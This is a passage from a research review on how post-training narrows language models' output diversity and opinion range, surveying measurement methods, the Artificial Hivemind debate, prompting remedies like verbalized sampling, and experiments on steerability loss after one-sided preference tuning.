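The n-gram measure pools all 16 stories and does not measure what they are about. It therefore gives a low score to a base model that repeats phrases within a story, even if every story has a different plot, and a high score to an assistant that tells nearly the same story 16 times in different words. Repetition probably explains the base model's very low score of 0.23, which rose to 0.36 at a temperature of 1.0. On other tasks, outputs became less varied in both wording and meaning. On the XSum news summaries, the n-gram score fell from 0.67 to 0.48 in the Instruct line.

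Averaging several diversity measures can hide a loss in one of them. Janiak and colleagues took a LLaMA-7B model after SFT and tuned it further with PPO, DPO, KTO (which learns from single responses marked good or bad) or ORPO (which adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss). Their overall diversity score, which averages n-grams, embeddings and a version of the contradiction measure, barely differed between methods. But embedding distance on its own was lower than after SFT for every method except ORPO.

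They conclude that a higher sampling temperature can largely make up for the lost diversity. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 made every model's responses more varied and somewhat less concise, without reducing factual accuracy. But the gap in embedding distance between the tuned models and the SFT model was measured at 1.0, so raising the temperature to that level doesn't remove it.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) measured stylistic habits rather than differences between responses. It compared how often 24 features, such as headers, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", appeared in model outputs and in human-written text. In four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the average distortion relative to human text did not differ significantly between the two versions (p ≥ 0.26). Mahapatra concludes that alignment training doesn't make the distortion worse.

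The data are too noisy to support that conclusion. Between the base and instruct versions, the average feature rose from 8 to 105 times its human frequency in OLMo-1B, from 4 to 11 times in Llama 3.2 3B and from 3 to 7 times in Mistral-7B, but fell from 12 to 11 times in Llama 3.1 8B. A few extreme features dominate these averages, so even the 13-fold rise in OLMo-1B isn't statistically significant. OLMo-1B-Instruct, for example, used headers about 2,000 times as often as the human text did. The counts do show, however, that base models already overuse some of these features. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" at 178 times the human rate, the most of any model tested.

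### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

A model's outputs become less varied as it makes fewer mistakes, because there are many ways to be wrong. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct responses, the researchers who tested Olmo 3 measured embedding distance on six tasks with checkable answers, both over all responses and over only the correct ones. If variety falls just as much among correct responses, the drop in mistakes can't explain the loss.

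The table shows the results of this test for the base model and the finished Instruct model. The last column is the fall among correct responses divided by the fall among all responses. IFEval tests whether a response follows instructions about its form, such as a length limit, and MBPP consists of short programming problems.

| Task | All responses | Correct responses only | Share of the fall that remains |
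|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety consisted of programs that didn't work, so losing it is an improvement, but on IFEval the correct responses became much more alike.

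The researchers' summary gives slightly different figures for the share of the loss that is real narrowing on most tasks, including 83 percent for IFEval. For MBPP it gives 38 percent, but the share calculated from the scores is about 62 percent for Instruct and 65 percent for Think. The 38 percent may be the share due to fewer mistakes. In a separate comparison of working MBPP programs, the average structural difference fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think, which also suggests substantial narrowing.

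This method is also biased, because it can only measure variety on prompts with at least two correct responses. The base model's figures therefore come mostly from easier problems, where correct solutions may differ less. On tasks where the base model was often wrong, the method may underestimate how much tuning reduced the variety of correct answers.

Variety among correct answers helps when a system samples several answers and takes a majority vote. On school arithmetic, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0 to 80.4 percent, but the finished Think model gained only 0.4 points. This difference is mostly because Think was already right 93 percent of the time. Algebra allows a fairer comparison because an RL-Zero model and the Think model with reasoning switched off were both about 49 percent accurate. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and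 it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model.

### Switching off written reasoning

The researchers tested whether the Think models give similar answers because their long reasoning leads them to the same conclusion each time. They did this by preventing the models from writing out their reasoning. The finished model's accuracy fell from 93 to 75 percent on school arithmetic and from 77 to 49 percent on algebra. Its embedding distance hardly changed, from 0.051 to 0.052 on arithmetic and from 0.062 to 0.064 on algebra. The researchers conclude that training has built the sameness into the model's weights, and that changing its output format can't undo it.

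The conclusion doesn't hold for summaries. Without reasoning, embedding distance doubled for summaries of Reddit posts, from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It rose from 0.091 to 0.220 for CNN/DailyMail articles and from 0.092 to 0.167 for XSum. On the other 12 tasks, the average was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. The more varied summaries were worse. On Reddit posts, the judge preferred the model's summaries to the references 38 percent of the time with reasoning and 13 percent without it.

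### How much of the loss comes from preference tuning?

In Olmo 3, DPO accounts for about a third of the Instruct line's total loss of output variety and 6 percent of the Think line's. But these shares depend on the order of the stages. Both lines end up with about the same variety, and DPO tends to remove the most on tasks where SFT removed the least. If variety rarely falls below a certain level, the stage that reaches that level first will account for most of the loss. DPO might have removed much of the same variety if it had come first.

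Karouzos and colleagues provide a second estimate, from a Llama 3.1 8B base model that they trained on the Reddit summaries. Embedding distance was 0.46 after SFT, 0.32 with ORPO and 0.24 with DPO, so DPO roughly halved the variety that SFT had left. These figures cover one model and one task, and they don't show how much variety SFT removed because they include no measurement from before SFT. ORPO also kept the most variety of the preference methods that Janiak and colleagues tested, perhaps because it continues to train on example responses.

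Preference tuning therefore reduces variety, but other stages can too. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a disagreement about values, and SFT, DPO and RLHF each made that side dominant in the models' default answers. Preference tuning may still be indirectly responsible for some of the variety lost during SFT, because preference-tuned assistants often write the SFT examples.

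## How much of the measured sameness is real

On open-ended requests, assistants repeat themselves and one another, but less than the best-known similarity scores suggest, because responses to the same request score fairly high even when their ideas differ. In comparisons with human writers, models' responses are still more alike than people's. Asking a model for several answers at once recovers some of the variety but usually lowers quality.

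### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 real chatbot requests that have many acceptable answers, such as a request for a motto for a social media page. They called the dataset Infinity-Chat. They had 25 models answer 100 of these requests 50 times each at a temperature of 1, and measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of the responses. (This is 1 minus the embedding distance used for Olmo 3.)

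In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". On average, the 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight models.

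The study's best-known example is the request "Write a metaphor about time". The responses formed a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver" on a two-dimensional plot of their embeddings. Jiang and colleagues named this convergence the Artificial Hivemind and warned that it could make human thinking more uniform.

The study didn't compare models before and after tuning, so it can't show whether preference tuning caused the convergence. It does suggest one way tuning could contribute. Reward models' scores correlated less with average human ratings when responses were about equally good. If a reward model scores one of two equally good responses higher, tuning will amplify a difference that people don't see. But some drop in correlation is expected, because correlations shrink when ratings cover a narrower range.

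### What a similarity of 0.8 means

A similarity score needs a null distribution, the range of scores that would occur if the suspected effect were absent. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether 0.8 is high. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with the similarity between responses to different requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than the baseline, because they share a topic, a language and usually a format. They propose a stricter baseline of responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor about a river and one about a thief.

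They built this null in two ways, using responses from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. For 50 requests, they clustered the embeddings and compared responses from different clusters. For 15 requests, they had Claude Fable 5 label each response's main idea from its text alone, and compared responses with different labels.

| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
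|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | – | 81% | 61% |

A pair with a similarity above 0.8 may therefore contain two different ideas. But the original pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so an effect remains. This ratio is rough because the 61 percent comes from responses by the same model, while the pairs with different ideas come from a pool of 43 models. Part of the difference may therefore reflect each model's own style.

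Comparison with the stricter null also can't show that models are more uniform than people, because that null contains only pairs with different ideas, and any group of human writers would sometimes repeat an idea too.

### The river metaphor and its rivals

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the time example with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, collecting 750 responses. Across 12 topics, the two dimensions of the plot captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation in the embeddings, and every clustering method found more than two clusters. Claude Fable 5 then labelled what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of responses, a sculptor in 18 percent, a pickpocket in 16 percent and a weaver in 14 percent, and many other comparisons were rarer. The figures add up to more than 100 percent because some responses used several metaphors. In the responses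 from the original study's 43 models, the river appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving in only 3.3 percent.

The two-cluster description was wrong, and correcting it makes the models look more uniform. Much of the tail came from 132 responses that offered a choice of metaphors, and five of the models wrote most of those. Of the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, 85.1 percent used the river.

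Time was also an unusually favourable example for the Hivemind claim, because it had the highest within-model similarity of the 12 topics. However, the average within-model similarity across all the topics was still 0.805, so the original measurement holds up on newer models.

### Comparisons with human writers

The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people might choose it very often too. Jiang and colleagues collected no human responses to compare with the models' responses. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three prompts, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

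Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, took a human baseline from OpenAssistant2, a set of conversations written by volunteers. They chose 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, most with at least three human answers, and had 23 open-weight models answer each prompt 50 times. They used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues.

| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
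|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, where the gap is 0.093. The gap was positive in all of the 13 languages except Basque. Switching to another model accounts for about half of the difference between resampling one model and asking another person.

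The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect similarity. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and used a second embedding model, the gap between the similarity of one model's answers and that of different people's answers fell only from 0.143 to 0.134. They didn't repeat this check for answers from different models, and about three human answers per prompt is a small sample. The study also didn't compare models before and after tuning. Wenger and Kenett, cited in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), similarly found that models' responses to standard creativity tasks were more alike than people's, even after adjusting for differences in structure.

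### Variety among usable answers

Random text is extremely varied but useless. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count only outputs that are good enough to use:

effective diversity = number of distinct valid outputs / number of outputs generated

The researchers tested models on 108 programming tasks that specify a program's input but not what the program should do with it. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input. Two programs count as the same if they return the same results for every test input. For stories, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini judge quality and similarity.

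Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 20 run, and all 20 do different things. A tuned model also writes 100 programs, of which 80 run, and those 80 do 50 different things. A larger share of the base model's working programs are distinct, but the tuned model gives the user 50 distinct programs instead of 20.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in several families of Llama models. Preference-tuned models wrote less varied valid programs than base or SFT models did, but so many more of their programs were valid that effective diversity rose. It also rose for stories. The result for programs agrees with the Olmo 3 results on HumanEval, where most of the lost variety consisted of programs that didn't work. However, the study's preference-tuned group included finished Tülu 3 models, whose last training stage was RLVR.

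The study also defines a pairwise version of the measure, which counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model would score about 0.5 on this version if half its programs were broken and the other half were working and identical, and 0 if all of them were working and identical.

### Models can be too varied

A model that stands in for a particular population can give responses that are too varied or too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides the chance that two of a model's responses match by the chance that two human responses match. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied, or over-dispersed. If people split 55 to 45 on a question, two of their responses match 50.5 percent of the time. Two responses from a model that splits 90 to 10 match 82 percent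 of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.6.

On three large opinion surveys, three of the four instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1. For programming problems, the measure was how similar the programs' structures were rather than whether they matched exactly. The two Gemma models were too uniform and the two Qwen models were too varied, with ratios ranging from 0.74 to 1.64 across the four. Some of the excess variety may come from mistakes, since the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python.

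### Recovering variety with a prompt

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse, also proposed a remedy called verbalized sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of one joke. They reason that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request, so a request for one joke produces a very common joke. But the most typical response to a request for a distribution of jokes should resemble the range of jokes in the pretraining data.

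On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one response at a time. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate the similarity of pairs of responses, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One response at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
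| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list achieved nearly all of the gain. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities added more.

The researchers also measured the diversity of poems from Tülu 3 70B at each training stage. The base model scored 45.4 percent. With ordinary requests, the score fell to 20.8 percent after SFT and 10.8 percent after DPO, so DPO removed about half of what SFT had left. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed near 30 percent at every stage after the base model. Preference tuning therefore made much of the variety harder to reach but did not erase it.

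Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found that a plain list did about as well as verbalized sampling, or better. They scored sets of answers by coverage, the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the best possible total. The table shows coverage in percent after 50 answers. Simple questions have a fixed set of answers, such as the countries of North America.

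| Prompt | Llama 8B, simple | GPT-4o, simple | Llama 8B, open-ended | GPT-4o, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List, in the user's message | 88.6 | 89.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| List with probabilities, in the user's message | 89.8 | 84.3 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| List, in the system prompt | 72.0 | 68.1 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 79.2 | 68.6 | 9.1 | 7.3 |

Asking for probabilities clearly helped in only one comparison, Llama 8B on simple questions with a system prompt, and it made GPT-4o worse when the request was in the user's message. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict with the human ratings. Liu and colleagues asked for as many answers as possible, and most of the answers were short, while Zhang and colleagues asked for about five poems or stories at a time.

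Asking for a list also lowers quality. When a model was chosen at random for each request, asking for one answer at a time gave 13.7 distinct answers out of 50, with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10 as scored by a reward model. Asking for all possible answers gave 27.8 distinct answers, but average quality fell to 3.7. Quality also declined as each list went on.

Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request instead of asking for a list. They wrote five alternatives in advance, one of which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the embeddings more varied. With the poet prompt, the effective number of directions in which the pooled embeddings varied rose from 43.7 to 120.2.

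The number of ideas changed much less. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the responses that a language model could classify. But the share of responses the model couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0 with the poet prompt, but this increase was not statistically significant.

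### Which studies measure the same thing?

The two Hivemind studies and the re-examination use the same embedding model and calculation for their main similarity scores. Zhang and colleagues' diversity score is 1 minus that average similarity, so a diversity of 10.8 percent for Tülu 3 after DPO corresponds to a similarity of about 0.89, and 30 percent with verbalized sampling corresponds to about 0.70, although the prompts differ. If this embedding model responds too strongly to style, all four sets of results share the error.

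Idea labels, counts of distinct answers and tests of what programs do are closer to measuring different ideas, but they also have errors. The classifier that Liu and colleagues used to decide whether two answers are equivalent agreed with human labels 79 percent of the time on its original test set. By these measures, asking for a list produces more distinct answers, but the evidence that rewording a request produces more ideas is weak.

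### Whether the remedy must come from training

Jiang and colleagues tested one method meant to increase variety without retraining, min-p sampling at a temperature of 2. Most of the similarity remained. In the version of their paper that Schaeffer and colleagues quote, they conclude that solutions "are needed at the model training level". In another version, they call training one part of a broader approach.

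Schaeffer and colleagues answer that other sampling methods might work even if one fails, and that the study didn't test any training remedy. They also point to human ratings collected by min-p's developers, which show no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling when reanalyzed.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, give a better reason to doubt that sampling methods can solve the problem. In 14 models, acceptable next tokens were mixed with unacceptable ones far down the ranking, so any cutoff excludes good tokens or admits bad ones. The models also put too much probability on a few acceptable tokens, and raising the temperature moves much of it to unacceptable ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues didn't test prompting, which changes the probabilities themselves, so their result doesn't conflict with the gains from asking for a list. They also didn't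 identify which training stage causes the problem.

Some evidence suggests that training can restore variety. When Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on human survey answers, every model's median ratio came within 10 percent of 1 on all three surveys after about 3,000 examples. They also prove that the gap between the model's and the population's chances of a match can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the population's distribution to the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. But small amounts of data can make matters worse, as when Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.2 on one survey early in training before recovering. The method also needs answers from the population the model is meant to represent.

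Training methods designed to preserve variety may protect only the kind that researchers usually measure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories became more uniform even in a model trained with such methods. A preliminary analysis traces this loss of variety to training that exploits and amplifies preferences implicit in the reward.

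## Narrower opinions and weaker response to requests for another view

Post-training can narrow the range of opinions a model expresses and make it worse at taking a different view when a user asks for one. Tests of released models give mixed results on the narrowing, partly because a model can represent a range of views in more than one way. The most detailed evidence that tuning can make models less responsive to such requests comes from an experiment that trained models towards one side of a disagreement.

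### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can represent people who disagree. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, as a set or in one response that combines them. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully takes a particular perspective when asked, such as that of a culture or a school of thought. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

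*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam et al., 2025) uses the example of a survey on how much people trust doctors and nurses. Suppose 25 percent answer "a lot", 50 percent "some", 10 percent "not much" and 15 percent "not at all". One model covers the reasonable views by explaining why people hold each of the four, but it picks "some" whenever it may give only one answer, so those answers don't match the public's distribution. Another model picks a single answer at random, in the public's proportions. Its answers match the distribution overall, but each user sees only one view. This model also isn't steerable if it still picks at random when a user asks how someone who distrusts doctors would answer.

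Evidence for one kind of pluralism is therefore not evidence for another, as the survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues. It adds that a change in a model's answers on request doesn't prove that the model is steerable, since the new answers may misrepresent the requested perspective.

Sorensen and colleagues discuss the limits of all three kinds. Listing several views can create false balance if some have little support. A model that speaks for groups on request may reduce them to stereotypes, and someone has to decide which perspectives to allow. A model that matches a population's opinions repeats the harmful ones as often as people hold them, and a general-purpose assistant has no obvious population to match.

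### Measuring the distance from a population

To test for distributional pluralism, researchers measure the distance between a model's answers and a population's. Kambhatla and colleagues use a measure called opinion alignment, which they take from earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues:

opinion alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of answer options, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other. Work here means the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale. Moving 10 percent of the probability from "a lot" to "some" costs 0.1, and moving it to "not at all" costs 0.3. (The formula printed in the paper has the 1 inside the fraction, but that version wouldn't range from 0 to 1, as the paper says it does.)

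The table compares five possible models with the survey result above.

| Model's answers (a lot / some / not much / not at all) | W | Opinion alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 25 / 50 / 10 / 15 (same as the public) | 0 | 100% |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.35 | 88% |
| 60 / 20 / 20 / 0 | 0.55 | 82% |
| Always "some" | 0.65 | 78% |
| Always "not at all" | 1.85 | 38% |

A model can score high without representing the population's views well. The model that always answers "some" scores 78 percent despite having no variety, and a model that ignores the question and spreads its answers evenly scores 88 percent. The KL divergence from the population to the model penalizes missing views much more heavily. It is infinite if a model never gives an answer that some people choose, as with the last three models in the table. But it ignores the order of the options, so it treats "some" and "not at all" as equally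 far from "a lot".

### Predicting what people do in experiments

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict people's responses in psychology experiments. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments, with 25.9 million responses in total. In one experiment, people press a key to indicate whether strings of letters such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English words.

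The model reads the transcript up to each of the person's responses and is scored by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that response. Like the next-token loss, this score rewards probabilities that match actual frequencies. The test therefore measures distributional pluralism, though mostly in behaviour rather than opinions.

In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, but the effect was small. Binz and colleagues measured it with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect. The average d was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that post-training had extended to images. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5,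 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

In experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues measured the share of human choices that each model's top response predicted correctly. This share was consistently lower in the post-trained models. Greater determinism alone would not change it, so tuning must also have changed which response the model considers most likely. Post-trained models may miss the noise in human behaviour because they are more deterministic, but the test doesn't show how much of their mismatch with human behaviour this explains. Researchers could find out by fitting a temperature to each model before comparing them.

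The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning. People make predictable mistakes when they reason, and a model that has learned to avoid those mistakes may be worse at predicting them. Post-training doesn't always have this effect. Centaur, a model that Binz and others had earlier fine-tuned on human responses from some of these experiments, predicted people's responses better than its starting model did, even on tasks it had not seen (d = 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10).

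The study compares base models with finished ones, so it can't show what preference tuning contributes.

### On opinion surveys, the direction varies

Kambhatla and colleagues tested the public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B after each training stage on three surveys. The Wellcome Global Monitor covers views on science and health around the world, OpinionQA covers American public opinion, and the World Values Survey covers moral and social values in dozens of countries. They asked each checkpoint what share of people would choose each option. They also sampled five answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7 and calculated the share of those answers that went to each option. The table shows opinion alignment in percent.

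| Survey and method | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, stated shares | 82.2 | 68.6 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Wellcome, sampled answers | 79.2 | 70.3 | 63.2 | 67.7 |
| OpinionQA, stated shares | 82.1 | 68.7 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| OpinionQA, sampled answers | 82.6 | 79.4 | 81.5 | 72.3 |
| World Values, stated shares | 84.5 | 87.2 | 89.1 | 86.6 |
| World Values, sampled answers | 70.7 | 68.1 | 70.5 | 74.9 |

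The finished model matched people less well than the base model did on the first two surveys, but slightly better on the World Values Survey. Whichever method the researchers used, DPO lowered alignment on the Wellcome questions and raised it a little on the other two surveys. With stated shares, SFT caused most of the loss on the first two surveys. SFT also caused much of the loss of variety in Olmo 3. Kambhatla and colleagues suspect that OLMo's post-training data happen to fit the people in the World Values Survey better.

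These figures come from a test set of about a tenth of the questions, only a handful per survey, so differences of a few points may not be reliable. The two methods also measure different things, since stated shares are the model's estimates of other people's opinions, while sampled answers show which opinions the model itself would express.

Much of the loss in stated shares was easy to reverse. Kambhatla and colleagues fitted a regression that converts a model's stated share for an option into the actual share. For most models, one to ten survey results were enough to fit the regression. After this correction, all four checkpoints scored between 83.9 and 86.3 percent on the Wellcome questions. Some of the gain may come from making the stated shares more even, because an even split can score well on this measure.

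Telling a model whom to represent helped much less. When the prompt described a demographic group, the average alignment of five finished models rose from 80.1 to 81.1 percent with stated shares and stayed at 64.0 percent with sampled answers. Binz and colleagues similarly found almost no benefit from describing a participant's age, nationality and other details (d between −0.02 and 0.02). They found this in both base and tuned models, so tuning can't be the main reason such descriptions help so little.

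### One long answer in place of several short ones

A test that makes a model choose one option can't measure whether it can also give the arguments for the others. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that tuned models often combine in one answer the content that a base model spreads across several. They asked Llama 2 7B and its chat version 434 yes-or-no questions on contentious topics and sampled five answers to each.

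The chat model's answers to the same question overlapped about twice as much in wording as the base model's did (0.36 compared with 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). But they were also much longer, averaging 412 words compared with 37. GPT-4 classified each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's presented both, which made the chat model more Overton-pluralistic. It was also less distributionally pluralistic, because its stance varied less from one sample to the next.

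Lake and colleagues tested whether tuning had suppressed anything useful, using 50 open-ended questions such as how to improve one's time management. GPT-4 rated how helpful each of the base model's answers was and how fully the chat model's answer covered it. The base answers that contained something missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful. They conclude that most of the apparent loss of diversity comes from removing poor content and combining the rest.

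This is a good objection to studies that only compare samples with each other, but it has several gaps. GPT-4 is a preference-tuned assistant, so it may underrate views that an assistant would not normally express. An answer classified as "both" isn't always an improvement, since one of the contentious questions was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. Llama 2 Chat had undergone SFT and RLHF, so the comparison covers post-training as a whole. Some of the change doesn't require training, since the base model's answers grew to 203 words and became more alike when the prompt included a few example exchanges.

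Later work has mostly built on the argument. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) repeats that Overton pluralism is compatible with the usual training process, because long conversational answers typically include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes covering several views an explicit training goal.

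The argument can't explain the losses that Binz and colleagues or Kambhatla and colleagues found, because their tests didn't allow answers that combine views. It matters more for everyday use, where people usually get a full written answer.

### Training towards one side of a disagreement

Dierking and colleagues, who showed that SFT, DPO and RLHF can each make one side of a disagreement dominant, designed their experiments to test directly whether preference tuning makes a model less steerable. None of the other studies discussed so far does this. They distinguish default collapse, in which a model nearly always takes one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any, from steerability loss, in which a model becomes worse at taking another perspective on request.

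The researchers used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers, which represent opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions. One dimension runs from group loyalty to individual choice, and another from equal standing to respect for hierarchy. The researchers trained a separate copy of a model to prefer each end of each dimension, for a total of 12 runs per method. They kept all questions about work and family out of training, along with a third of the rest.

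A question counts as steerable only if the model picks each side's answer when the prompt tells it to follow that side's principle without exception. The table shows Llama 3.1's average results on questions not used in its training. Another language model rated the position of written answers on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. The last column shows the effect of a repair described below.

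| Llama 3.1 | Before | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides on request | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Written answers: default (7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Written answers: on request (7 = side requested) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The model had learned a general preference, not just the answers to particular questions. On the work and family questions, it chose the trained side 99 percent of the time and could follow requests for either side on only 1 percent of them. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 also converged on the trained side and became harder to steer.

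The loss was much smaller when Llama 3.1 answered in its own words. When it was asked to argue for the side that training had opposed, its score fell from 6.28 before training to 5.12 afterwards, so on average it still leaned towards that side. It almost never chose that side when it had to pick one of two options.

With RLHF, Llama 3.1 chose the trained side by default 52 percent of the time with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.2, 90 percent with 0.02 and 92 percent with 0.001. On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell during training at every setting, and it fell faster when the penalty was weaker. Written answers did not show this pattern, and their score for following requests ended at 4.31 with a coefficient of 0.1 and 5.38 with 0.001. The multiple-choice results for RLHF are less reliable because some of the trained models assigned little probability to the letters A and B.

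Dierking and colleagues also trained reward models on divided preferences. When a random quarter of the questions had the opposite label, the reward model still scored the majority's side higher on most questions. With the weakest penalty, the language model then chose the majority's side 93 percent of the time, about as often as with unanimous labels. With 45 percent of the labels reversed, it did so 70 percent of the time. This fits the amplification of majority preferences expected from the RLHF objective, although the labels differed between questions rather than between people judging the same question.

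DPO on GPT-4.1 mini separated the two effects most clearly. The range of default opinions collapsed almost completely at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80 percent with a KL coefficient of 2 and fell below 25 percent with a coefficient of 0.05, which is within the range developers normally use. A model can therefore learn a very strong default and remain steerable if the KL penalty is strong enough.

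### Can the model not recognise the other view, or does it decline to give it?

A model that fails to take a requested view may be unable to identify which answer expresses it, or may identify that answer and still give its own. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues showed the model a principle and two answers and asked which answer matched the principle, regardless of the model's own preference. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed this recognition test. On a smaller number, it recognised both sides but still did not follow both. The researchers conclude that the loss of steerability mostly goes with a loss of recognition, and that failure to follow a recognised view explains only a small share.

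The low recognition scores seem to reflect a strong habit more than a lost understanding of the principles. To pass, a model has to choose correctly for both sides, so one that guessed at random would pass about a quarter of the time. The trained Llama 3.1 passed only 11 percent of the time, probably because it chose the trained side whichever principle the prompt described. Its written answers still leaned towards the requested side, which supports this interpretation.

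A second experiment also complicates the link between recognition and steerability. It used survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. Before training, the model already gave the liberal group's answer to 82 percent of these questions. SFT towards either group lowered steerability from 46 to 31 percent but raised recognition from 13 to 33 percent. On a smaller set of questions that divide atheists and Protestants, steerability fell from 42 to 32 percent while recognition rose from 14 to 19 percent.

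Dierking and colleagues tested whether recognition could be restored by training the collapsed Llama 3.1 models only on recognition questions, with both sides represented. This brought steerability back to 95 percent and left the default mostly in place, as the last column of the table shows. On the political questions, steerability also rose, from 31 to 66 percent, and the trained default stayed at 90 percent.

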